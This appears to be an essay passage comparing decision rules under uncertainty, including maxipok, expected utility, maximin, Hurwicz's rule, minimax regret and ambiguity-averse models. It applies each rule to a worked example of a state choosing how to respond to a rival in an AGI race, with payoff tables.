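The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, maxipok, that needs only two grades of outcome. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes it, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth before its time or permanently ruins most of what such life could have achieved. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern, so a government using it to pursue its national interest would be applying it beyond its intended use.

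In the race example, if a safe second place counts as OK, the chance of an OK outcome is 0.75 with racing and 0.95 with restraint, so the rule favours restraint. But if a winning rival would impose a permanent tyranny, coming second might count as an existential catastrophe. The chance of an OK outcome is then 0.525 with racing and 0.285 with restraint, so the rule favours racing. The rule effectively sets *u* to either 1 or 0, so people who disagree about the rival will apply the same rule and still disagree about whether to race.

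In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that maxipok assumes possible futures cluster at two levels of value. Maximising the chance of the better cluster gives nearly the same advice as expected utility if that assumption holds, but otherwise ignores differences that matter. Their example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government. Expected utility favours the status quo, which has an expected value of 0.99 against the world government's 0.95, and would favour the world government only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

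The rule is too coarse for a chooser who cares about control as well as survival, because it treats all acceptable futures alike, including those in which the chooser can no longer correct its mistakes.

### Where a value of *h* could come from

Expert surveys cover few of the probabilities needed to rank the options. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty per cent of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Answers like these could help estimate the probability of catastrophe in a race, but not the probability that a foreign government would keep a deal.

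Analysts who study the rival are better placed to judge, but averaging their estimates can hide how much they disagree. If one puts *h* at 0.2 and another at 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the best option is defence, although on their own estimates the first would engage and the second would attack. A cabinet that sees only the average won't know that neither analyst's estimate supports defence.

Base rates, meaning how often something happened in similar cases, have the opposite problem of too few cases, so the way an analyst classifies a single case can change the recommendation. Perhaps the closest precedent for sole possession of AGI is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to destroy the Soviet Union. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no aggressive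 uses in one case, the estimate is 1/3, and the table favours engagement. An analyst who thinks American pressure on Moscow counts as using a decisive advantage gets 2/3, and the table favours containment.

A study of preventive attack offers a more structured approach. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when AGI might tempt states to go to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables:

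- the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, whether that means war or excessive coercive demands once the rival is stronger.

These variables closely match parts of the running table. The shift in power is the decisive advantage assumed in both columns. Effectiveness is the attack's 60% chance of working, and the main cost is the war worth 5 that follows if it fails. Only the last variable resembles *h*. A leader who is sure that a rival is hostile may still have no reason to attack, because the attack wouldn't work or would do too much harm.

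Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. War appears more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. According to the passages Clark quotes, the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last.

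This finding concerns how often states would attack, so it does not show that *h* is low. War could be unlikely even if most rivals were aggressive, as long as attacking was unattractive. The finding is better evidence about the risk that a frightened rival attacks the chooser, which belongs in the estimate of catastrophe from racing. A leading state should also take it as a warning about its own reasoning, because a state that already has AGI may be the one most tempted to strike.

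Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the finding. Patell and Guest observe that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary dramatically, with Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme and Hendrycks and his at the high one. Leaders' beliefs could also change, and Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Kreps, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. Delaney notes that doubts about whether large language models will scale to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Rendall and colleagues think such scepticism makes preventive war less likely for now, because policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They expect the danger to be much greater if one side could see that the other's AI was improving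 itself at an explosive rate.

### Giving the types equal weight

An analyst who has no reason to think one type more likely than another might give every type the same probability. John Maynard Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference. With two types, *h* is 1/2, and defence has the highest expected utility, at 50, followed by engagement and containment at 47.5 each and pre-emption at 35.

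With equal weights, the ranking depends on how the analyst divides the rival's possible types. Suppose the analyst splits aggressive rivals into those who want to dominate their region and those who want to dominate the world, with the same payoffs for both. Each of the three types now gets a weight of 1/3, so the probability of aggression rises to 2/3 and containment becomes the best option, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the rival. Each of the remaining options comes out best under some other division.

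| Types with equal weight | *h* | Engage | Defend | Contain | Pre-empt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 restrained, 1 aggressive | 1/3 | **61.7** | 56.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 restrained, 1 aggressive | 1/2 | 47.5 | **50.0** | 47.5 | 35.0 |
| 1 restrained, 2 aggressive | 2/3 | 33.3 | 43.3 | **45.0** | 40.0 |
| 1 restrained, 4 aggressive | 4/5 | 22.0 | 38.0 | 43.0 | **44.0** |

The principle works for a die because its six faces are physically alike, which is a good reason to assign equal probabilities to the faces rather than to, say, "six" and "not six". A rival's possible aims have no such symmetry. An intelligence service whose staff work on imagining new ways an enemy could be dangerous will list more aggressive types, and weighting all types equally would then raise *h* just because the staff had listed more of them.

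The same flaw affects the base-rate estimate, because Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible long-run frequency as equally likely. That assumption determines much of the estimate when there is only one case, though it would hardly matter with thousands.

### The Bayesian case for a single number

Bayesians hold that a rational chooser should have definite probabilities even when the evidence is this thin. Savage's version of the argument begins with preferences between acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every state of the world. In ordinary words, his main conditions are these:

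- The chooser can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- She obeys the sure-thing principle, so she ignores payoffs that two acts share.
- How she ranks outcomes does not depend on the state in which they occur.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- She prefers at least one outcome to another.
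- She can divide the states so finely that changing what happens in any one small part would not reverse a strict preference.

Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions, plus a technical one for acts with infinitely many outcomes, chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Her choices determine a single set of probabilities and, except for the zero point and unit of their scale, her utilities.

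Two of the conditions fit the running table only after some adjustment. A successful attack is worth 80 against an aggressive rival and 30 against a restrained one, so its value seems to depend on the state. An analyst can avoid this problem by describing the outcomes fully, since removing a real danger is a different outcome from wrecking a harmless programme. The table's two columns are also far too coarse for the last condition. The usual remedy is to add irrelevant events, such as a long series of coin tosses, which can divide each state as finely as needed.

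A second argument, from sure loss, shows that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an adviser will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the rival is aggressive, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is restrained. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. A government can make a similar mistake with its budget if one department plans as if *h* were 0.8 and another as if it were 0.2. Each plan may look sensible alone, but together they may cost more and achieve less than a single consistent policy.

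The objection is that a precise *h* would be made up. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in a paper for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found that deep technical uncertainty was a central theme. They write that the future characteristics of AI are so unclear that people can hold radically different and often incompatible visions of the security landscape. An official who reports *h* = 0.63 after hearing such interviews overstates what anyone knows, and the second decimal place could never be worth defending with the payoffs in the running example.

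A Bayesian can answer that the probability merely records a judgement the government has to make anyway, since it must choose some option. She may add that people who start with different probabilities tend to converge as they share more evidence. But this convergence is much less reliable when the evidence is about a rival that is hiding its type than when it comes from a thousand tosses of a coin.

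Savage's first condition is also open to doubt here, because it requires the chooser to rank every pair of acts, including bets on matters about which she has almost no information. An adviser who would pay at most 30 cents for the ticket on an aggressive rival, and would sell it for no less than 70, has no single price for it. Nobody can use those prices to trap her into a sure loss, so the argument from sure loss gives her no reason to settle on a single probability. If she takes 0.3 to 0.7 as her range for *h*, engagement, defence and containment are each best for some values in that range, but pre-emption never is. She can therefore rule out pre-emption, but to choose among the other three she needs a decision rule for ranges of probability.

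## Ranking them with no probabilities at all

If an adviser can't rule out any value of *h*, let alone narrow it to between 0.3 and 0.7, she has only the payoffs to go on. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance, and around 1950 several mathematicians and economists proposed rules for it. The table shows the figures needed for three of the best-known rules. An option's regret is the best payoff in the column (90 against a restrained rival, 50 against an aggressive one) minus the option's own payoff.

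| Option | Worst case | Best case | Regret if restrained | Regret if aggressive | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-empt | 20 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Contain | **40** | 55 | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| Defend | 30 | 70 | 20 | 20 | **20** |
| Engage | 5 | **90** | 0 | 45 | 45 |

### Maximin

Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), scores each option by its worst case and recommends the highest score:

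score(option) = lowest U(option, state) over all states

Maximin ranks containment first, with a worst-case payoff of 40. Pre-emption scores only 20, its payoff if the rival is restrained. Using maximin therefore differs from assuming that the rival is aggressive, because a chooser who was sure of that would choose pre-emption for its payoff of 50, the highest in the aggressive column.

In the statistical theory, the chooser can also randomise. A government that attacked with probability 1/3 and otherwise contained the rival would have an expected payoff of 43.3 against either type, which is higher than 40. Few cabinets would decide on war at random, so the comparisons here cover only the four plain options.

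### Hurwicz's rule

Leonid Hurwicz wanted a rule that also gave some weight to the best case. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to a short discussion paper he wrote in February 1951. The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and calculates

score(option) = α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case

When α = 0, this rule is the same as maximin. In the running table, containment scores highest when α is below 0.40, defence when α is between 0.40 and 0.56, and engagement when α is above 0.56. Pre-emption never scores highest, because containment has both a better worst case and a better best case.

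Those thresholds mirror the ones for expected utility. For engagement, defence and containment, the best case is a restrained rival, so α takes the place of 1 − *h* in the calculation. But α measures how cautious the chooser is, so no intelligence report could show that it was too high.

The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. With ten rival types, an option worth 90 against nine of them and 5 against the tenth would score the same as one worth 90 against a single type and 5 against the other nine.

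### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose greatest regret is smallest:

regret(option, state) = best U available in that state − U(option, state)

Defence wins, because the chooser can never fall more than 20 points short of the best option for the type it actually faces.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, rejected Wald's version because it can make evidence worthless. In his example, a man suspects that his ladder is defective. If he replaces it, he loses 1 unit of utility whether or not the old one is sound. If he uses the old one, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Replacing it has the better worst case, so under maximin he replaces it even if every test suggests it is sound.

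The same fault appears in the running table if an attack is impossible. Containment is then the best option against an aggressive rival, and any plan that might engage such a rival by mistake has a worst case below 40. Maximin therefore selects containment even if a spy who is right 99% of the time reports that the rival is restrained. Minimax regret uses the spy's report, because engaging if she reports restraint and containing if she reports aggression has a maximum expected regret of 0.35, compared with 20 for always defending.

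Savage never claimed much for his rule, which he called a rule of thumb. In a preface written in 1971, he listed minimax rules among the statistical devices he had come to think were ill-founded.

### Taking an option off the agenda

Suppose the legislature bans any deal with the rival, which removes engagement as an option. The best payoff against a restrained rival is now 70, so the regrets change.

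| Option | Regret if restrained | Regret if aggressive | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-empt | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Contain | 15 | 10 | **15** |
| Defend | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Minimax regret now recommends containment instead of defence, although neither option's payoffs have changed and the rule had never recommended engagement. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to the rule because of such switches. Savage compared the switch to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will have a duck instead of a chicken. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid this problem because they score each option only on its own payoffs.

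Anyone who controls which options are considered can exploit this fault. A minister who prefers containment to defence can get it chosen by having engagement removed from the list, without arguing for containment itself. An aggressive rival that would rather face strong defences than export controls can keep engagement on the list by offering a deal, even one it intends to break. As long as the offer stays open, a chooser who follows the rule will pick defence over containment.

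Only some options can change how the others rank. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives a set of axioms that single out minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged unless it is the sole best option in some state. In the running table, engagement and pre-emption are each the sole best option in some state. Removing pre-emption happens to leave defence on top, with a maximum regret of 20 against 35 for both containment and engagement.

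The effect is partly defensible, because containing a restrained rival wastes more if a good deal was available than if it wasn't. That is a reason to think worse of containment when a deal is possible, but it is less clear why it should make containment worse than defence.

### Which worst cases are on the list

Maximin scores each option by its worst outcome, so the ranking depends heavily on which bad cases the analyst includes. Suppose she adds a column for a rival that already has a decisive advantage, against which nothing helps much. Pre-emption is worth 3 there, defence 2, and containment and engagement 1 each. Pre-emption now ranks first under maximin because it beats defence by one point in that column, however unlikely the case may be. Defence still ranks first under minimax regret, since no regret in the new column exceeds 2.

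Splitting a column can also change which option is recommended. The payoff of 40 for containing an aggressive rival already allows for retaliation. Suppose it combines a 20% chance of a war worth 5 with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 48.75. If the analyst gives the war its own column and leaves the other options' payoffs unchanged, containment's worst case falls to 5 and defence becomes the maximin choice. The expected-utility ranking does not change. A determined analyst could probably find a route to catastrophe for every option, and all four would then rank equal under maximin.

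### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known dispute about maximin concerns justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents or position in it. He argued that they would use maximin and so judge institutions by how well the worst-off person does under them.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied with an everyday example. Someone in New York can choose between a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an excellent one in Chicago, but she has to fly to take the Chicago job. Since the plane might crash, under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe flying is and however much she wants the other job. Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to base the choice entirely on an unlikely disaster, however low its probability.

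He also denied that maximin avoids probabilities, arguing that anyone who follows it acts as if the worst case were certain or nearly certain. In the running table, that would mean being sure of aggression when considering engagement and sure of restraint when considering an attack. No single value of *h* is consistent with both, though maximising expected utility would also lead to containment at any *h* between 0.60 and 0.78.

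Rawls did not recommend maximin for ordinary choices like the one between the two jobs. He thought it reasonable in situations with three features:

- the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities;
- she cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum she can guarantee;
- the other options have outcomes she could hardly accept.

When a rival's aims are unknown, the chooser may well have no basis for assigning probabilities. Engagement also has an outcome that is hard to accept. It is less clear that defence does, because its worst case of 30 is only 10 below the 40 that containment guarantees. But the chooser in the running example cares a good deal about gains above 40, since she values engagement with a restrained rival at 90.

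Suppose she didn't care about such gains, so that her payoff for every outcome now above 45 was exactly 45. Containment would then have the highest expected utility for any *h* between 0 and 0.83. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives reasonable advice only when expected utility gives the same advice or nearly so.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither had simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Harsanyi assumed people had an equal chance of being anyone in society, which models impersonality. If Moehler is right, Rawls's case for maximin is of limited help to a government facing a rival. That government leaves out probabilities because it lacks evidence, and it should presumably put them back when evidence arrives.

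### Why no rule meets every demand

Another way to compare the rules is to list the conditions that a good rule should meet and check which rules meet them. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, took this approach in a RAND memorandum that appeared in a book in 1954. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, builds on Milnor's axioms to prove that no rule can satisfy all of these five conditions:

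- **Transitivity:** the ranking is transitive, for ties as well as for preferences.
- **Symmetry:** if the only difference between two options is that their payoffs in two states are swapped, they are equally good.
- **Splitting:** dividing a state into two duplicates does not change the ranking.
- **Expansion:** adding an option does not change how the others rank against each other.
- **Dominance:** an option that dominates another is better than it.

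The proof needs only three options. The names of the states here are added for illustration.

| Option | Restrained | Aggressive, regional aims | Aggressive, global aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If only A and B are available and the two aggressive types are treated as one, A yields 2 and 1 while B yields 1 and 2, so by symmetry they are equally good. Splitting the aggressive type in two leaves them equal. C is B with the payoffs in the outer columns swapped, so B and C are also equally good. By the expansion condition, both results still hold when all three options are available, and transitivity then makes A and C equally good. But by dominance C must be better than A, because it does better against an aggressive rival with regional aims and just as well otherwise.

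Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all rate A, B and C as equal and so violate dominance. Minimax regret also violates expansion, as deleting engagement showed. Giving the states equal weight ranks C above A but violates the splitting condition. Gustafsson concludes that this familiar fault is a poor reason to prefer another rule to equal weights, because any rule that meets the other four conditions must also violate splitting.

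Savage's remedy was to discard dominated options before choosing. This rules out A. But A still ties with B, and B with C, while C is better than A, so the ranking is no longer transitive. Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, deliberately relax transitivity. They find that only three criteria satisfy their remaining conditions, and none of the rules discussed here is among them.

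Milnor's axioms do not always justify attention to the worst state either. Puppe and Schlag consider cases in which every payoff in the bad states is lower than every payoff in the good ones. A rule that ignores the bad states and applies maximin to the rest then satisfies the axioms too. An analyst could therefore satisfy the axioms while leaving out the hopeless column that made maximin recommend an attack.

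### Answering to a public, an ally or a successor

Since logic alone doesn't pick a rule, a chooser may reasonably consider who will judge the decision. Maximin lets a leader guarantee to the public that containment is worth at least 40 whatever the rival wants, without disclosing or defending any estimate of the rival's intentions.

Minimax regret gives a leader an answer to critics. Savage imagined someone urging a different option on him because of long experience or a tip from a broker. He would reply that his own choice could lose him only a small amount, while the alternative could lose him more. A leader who chose defence could likewise say that she risked falling up to 20 points short of the best option, while an attack risked 70 and a deal 45. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend the rule to elected decision-makers because they may have to justify their choices afterwards.

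However, the public can blame the leader only for mistakes that come to light. After an attack, the public may never learn which type the rival was, so the 70 points lost by attacking a restrained rival may stay hidden, while the 45 lost by trusting an aggressive one will be revealed. A leader who minimised blame instead of regret would therefore lean towards attack. Savage preferred the word "loss", partly because "regret" suggests that the chooser always finds out.

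Allies may agree about what outcomes are worth but disagree about the rival. One might put *h* at 0.2 and another at 0.9. For such groups, Savage suggested a version of his rule that does use probabilities. Each member works out how much expected utility she would lose under each option compared with the one she thinks best. The group then chooses the option whose largest loss to any member is smallest.

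| Option | Loss according to the ally at 0.2 | Loss according to the ally at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-empt | 47 | 0 |
| Contain | 21 | 5.5 |
| Defend | 11 | 13 |
| Engage | 0 | 33.5 |

They compromise on defence, but if engagement becomes impossible, they switch to containment. This switch is less strange in a group than in one person. Savage's example is a banquet committee that is about to order chicken, hears that goose is available and compromises on duck. He admitted that the rule is undemocratic, since an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or ten do. He also admitted that members might lie about their probabilities to sway the result.

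A government's successors have to live with a choice they had no say in. Rawls thought a maximin choice would be easier to justify to descendants than one based on equal probabilities. Harsanyi thought the opposite, because everyone except the worst-off could complain about what their ancestors had given up for the worst-off person's sake. A government that inherits a policy of containing a rival would have a similar complaint if the rival turned out to be restrained, since its predecessor gave up 35 points to guard against a danger that did not exist.

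Hurwicz's rule at least records a government's caution as a number, α. If α was 0.3, a new government can see why the old one chose containment, and can raise α to 0.5 and switch to defence. It would have to justify the change as a matter of attitude, because nothing it learns about the rival can show that either figure is correct.

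## Ranking them with a range of probabilities

The rules for ignorance don't use any information the chooser has about *h*. Suppose the evidence is too weak to support a single number, but the chooser's advisers agree that *h* is between 0.1 and 0.7, inclusive. Decision theorists represent this state of belief by a set of probabilities, here every value of *h* in that range.

The simplest way to use the range is to take its midpoint, 0.4, and maximise expected utility. Engagement then ranks first, with 56 against 54 for defence. But a range of 0.39 to 0.41 would give the same ranking, and many people would choose more cautiously when the range is wide. The table shows how each option does across the range, and its last two columns give the scores under two more cautious rules.

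| Option | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.4 | *h* = 0.7 | Lowest in range | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 81.5 | **56** | 30.5 | 30.5 | 49.9 |
| Defend | 66 | 54 | 42 | 42 | **52.6** |
| Contain | 53.5 | 49 | 44.5 | **44.5** | 48.8 |
| Pre-empt | 23 | 32 | 41 | 23 | 30.7 |

### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known rule for a set of probabilities. It scores each option by its lowest expected utility anywhere in the set:

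score(option) = lowest EU(option, *h*) over all *h* in the range

In the running table, each expected utility rises or falls steadily with *h*, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. This is *h* = 0.1 for pre-emption and *h* = 0.7 for the other three options. Containment ranks first because its lowest value, 44.5, is the highest of the four. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility if the range is a single value, and the same as maximin if the range runs from 0 to 1.

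Gilboa and Schmeidler proved which preferences lead to this rule. The chooser must have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, and she must never rank an option below another that does no better in any state. Two further conditions replace the stronger independence condition behind expected utility:

- **Certainty independence:** combining two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which of them she prefers.
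- **Uncertainty aversion:** if she is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A mixture can be better than either option alone, as it is for the adviser who put *h* between 0.3 and 0.7. A ticket that pays $1 if the rival is aggressive is worth 30 cents to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if the rival is restrained. If a fair coin decides which ticket she gets, her chance of winning is one half whatever *h* is, so the coin toss is worth 50 cents to her. Someone with a single probability who was indifferent between the tickets would value each at 50 cents and gain nothing from the coin.

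### The smooth rule

Maxmin takes account only of the least favourable *h*, even if the chooser finds 0.7 much less credible than 0.1. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let her weight the values by how credible they are:

score(option) = sum over *h* of weight(*h*) × φ(EU(option, *h*))

The weights are her probabilities for which value of *h* is right, and φ is an increasing function that captures her attitude to not knowing that value. If φ is a straight line, she maximises expected utility at the average *h*. If φ gets flatter as it rises, a shortfall counts for more than an equal gain, which makes her averse to ambiguity.

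Suppose two equally credible intelligence agencies put *h* at 0.1 and 0.7, and φ is the natural logarithm. Engagement's score is the average of ln 81.5 and ln 30.5, which equals ln 49.9. The chooser would be indifferent between engagement and an option with an expected utility of 49.9 on both estimates. This figure is called the certainty equivalent, and the last column of the table lists it for each option. Defence now has the highest. Compared with the expected utilities at the midpoint, uncertainty about *h* lowers the figure by 6.1 points for engagement, 1.4 for defence and 0.2 for containment.

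A more sharply curved φ moves the choice further. For a chooser whose aversion to ambiguity is constant, Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ(*x*) = −e^(−*kx*)/*k*, where a larger *k* means more aversion. With the same two estimates, engagement ranks first for *k* below about 0.008, defence from there to about 0.10, and containment above that. As *k* grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of maxmin.

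Under the logarithmic rule, adding the same amount to every payoff can change the ranking, which doesn't happen under expected utility or the exponential form. Adding 100, for example, moves engagement back into first place, ahead of defence by 153.9 to 153.5. An analyst who uses the logarithm therefore has to defend the choice of zero as well as the payoffs. In the running table zero is catastrophe, so the logarithm describes someone who becomes more averse to ambiguity as her prospects get closer to catastrophe.

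Klibanoff and colleagues think the main advantage of their rule is that it separates belief from attitude. The weights describe what the chooser believes, and φ describes how she feels about not knowing more. Under maxmin, by contrast, a minister who reports a range of 0.1 to 0.7 may have less information than a colleague who reports 0.2 to 0.5, or may be more cautious. Epstein disputes that the smooth rule achieves this separation in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (2010). He describes an Ellsberg-style experiment that he thinks creates difficulties for the axioms that the claim rests on.

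### Permissible options

The philosopher Isaac Levi asked less of a range. Under his test of E-admissibility, an option passes if it has the highest expected utility for at least one *h* in the set:

EU(option, *h*) ≥ EU(every other option, *h*) for some *h* in the range

Engagement, defence and containment pass, as they would with the adviser's range of 0.3 to 0.7. Pre-emption fails because it would pass only if the range included an *h* above 0.78. As Elga (2010) explains in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Levi also required a rational choice to meet further conditions that depend on the chooser's values. For instance, a cautious government might choose containment, the permissible option with the best worst case.

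Levi's test and maxmin can conflict. Suppose the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and a fifth option is worth 43 against either type. At every *h* some other option has a slightly higher expected utility, so the fifth option isn't E-admissible. Yet its lowest expected utility is 43, while containment's is now 41.5, so maxmin ranks the fifth option first.

Another approach is Martin Starr's domain criterion, which recommends the option that is best on the largest share of the possible probabilities (Mogensen and Thorstad, *Tough enough?*, 2020). Engagement is best on 57% of the range from 0.1 to 0.7, defence on 26% and containment on 17%, so the criterion recommends engagement. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it relies on a uniform probability over probabilities. A chooser who declined to name one value of *h* but uses this criterion is implicitly treating every value in the range as equally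 likely.

### Whether caution can lead to an attack

In these calculations, aversion to ambiguity moves the choice from engagement to defence and then to containment, but never to pre-emption. Part of the reason is that the range stops at 0.7, and containment has a higher expected utility than pre-emption at every *h* below 0.78. Any rule that favours an option with higher expected utility throughout the range will therefore rank containment above pre-emption.

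Extending the range doesn't necessarily change this. Over the full range from 0 to 1, where maxmin is the same as maximin, containment still beats pre-emption, because attacking a restrained rival is also a disaster. Maxmin can even rank an attack below containment when expected utility supports the attack. If the range is 0.7 to 0.9, expected utility at the midpoint of 0.8 is 44 for pre-emption and 43 for containment, but the lowest expected utility in the range is 41 for pre-emption and 41.5 for containment.

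Still, it is easy to find numbers that overturn this result. With the payoffs unchanged, suppose the range of probabilities is 0.7 to 1 and the chooser's best single estimate is 0.75. Expected utility at 0.75 favours containment by 43.75 to 42.5, while maxmin favours pre-emption by 41 to 40.

A less harmful attack would have the same effect at much lower values of *h*. Suppose pre-empting a restrained rival were worth 45 instead of 20, perhaps because the attack was a covert act of sabotage that seldom led to war. Over the original range of 0.1 to 0.7, pre-emption's lowest expected utility would be 45.5, just ahead of containment's 44.5. At the midpoint, engagement would still be far ahead of pre-emption, at 56 to 47, and the logarithmic rule would still favour defence, so only a very strong aversion to ambiguity would lead to the attack.

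Pre-emption can also win because the alternatives are weak. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a rival with superintelligence would outpace any defence. Suppose containment is worth only 15 and defence only 10 against an aggressive rival, and the probability range is 0.1 to 0.9.

| Option | *h* = 0.5 | Lowest from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | **47.5** | 13.5 |
| Defend | 40 | 16 |
| Contain | 35 | 19 |
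| Pre-empt | 35 | **23** |

Here caution leads the chooser to switch from engagement to an attack. Anyone who argues for restraint because of ambiguity therefore has to show that attacking a harmless rival would do significant harm and that the milder options would do some good against a dangerous one.

### Refusing free information

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone should be averse to ambiguity at all. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that choices like those in Ellsberg's urn problems look reasonable only if the chooser acts just once.

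One of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A chooser who follows maxmin can win a prize of 10 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. She prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, to a bet on "black or yellow", whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/3. Suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she has to choose between red and black. If it isn't yellow, the chance of black is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3, so she will switch to black.

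If she foresees the switch, she would rather not find out. By her original standard, the bet she keeps by staying ignorant is worth 6.7, and the one she would switch to is worth 3.3. She would pay up to 3.3 to avoid free information. If she doesn't foresee the switch, she can do even worse by paying a fee to get the red bet and then exchanging it for the black one, which she could have had without the fee.

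An intelligence report can have the same effect on the running example. Suppose the chooser is confident that *h* is 0.4 and plans to engage. A spy offers to tell her the rival's type, but the spy may be working for the rival. She knows only that the report will be right with some probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the same for both types. If she updates on every probability in that range, a report of aggression leaves *h* anywhere from 0.07 to 0.86, and so does a report of restraint. Under maxmin, either report makes her switch to containment, so anyone could wreck the talks by sending her a report she couldn't assess. At *h* = 0.4, engagement was worth 56 and containment 49, so she would give up as much as 7 points to avoid hearing the report.

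Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour follows from a trade-off and is not a mistake. A theory of choice can combine any two of these three features in full:

- it allows every kind of attitude to ambiguity;
- a choice depends only on what can still happen, a property called consequentialism;
- the chooser later wants to carry out the plan she thought best at the start, a property called dynamic consistency.

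Savage's theory satisfies the last two and, through the sure-thing principle, excludes aversion to ambiguity. A chooser who is averse to ambiguity has to relax one of those two. If she gives up dynamic consistency but foresees her later choices, she may avoid information because it would stop her from carrying out her plan. Siniscalchi points out that information would never harm her if she could bind herself to the plan. In the spy example, a chooser who had committed herself to engagement could listen to the report without being harmed by it.

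Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who flushes away her cigarettes is guarding against a physical craving, whereas a person can change how she thinks about uncertainty once she sees where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study the preferences people hold after such reflection. In his view, if someone has seen the consequences and still keeps her preferences, calling them embarrassing only expresses the critic's own taste. But he agrees that it is irrational to end up with a bet minus a fee when the same bet was free.

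Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff would give up consequentialism instead. In the urn example, their chooser discards the probabilities that would make her abandon her plan and updates the rest. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that she can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on what she had planned or on money she has already spent. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings but sees nothing illogical in the approach.

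A government can in practice bind itself, for example through a treaty or a law. But a commitment strong enough to stop it from changing course over a worthless report may also stop it from responding to a good one.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain Ellsberg's results in a way that makes their criticism less damaging here. They suggest that people learn to avoid unclear odds because in ordinary life an opponent may have rigged the odds, and then wrongly carry the habit into laboratories where nobody has. A rival that hides its type is such an opponent, so on their account caution towards it can be rational because of the rival's strategy, not because of a taste for known odds. In *Rejoinder* (2009), they also credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with exposing real gaps in the Bayesian approach, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

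### Elga's two bets

Elga argues more directly against ranges of probability, using a pair of bets on any uncertain claim, such as the claim that the rival is aggressive.

| Bet | Restrained rival | Aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| A | win $15 | lose $10 |
| B | lose $10 | win $15 |

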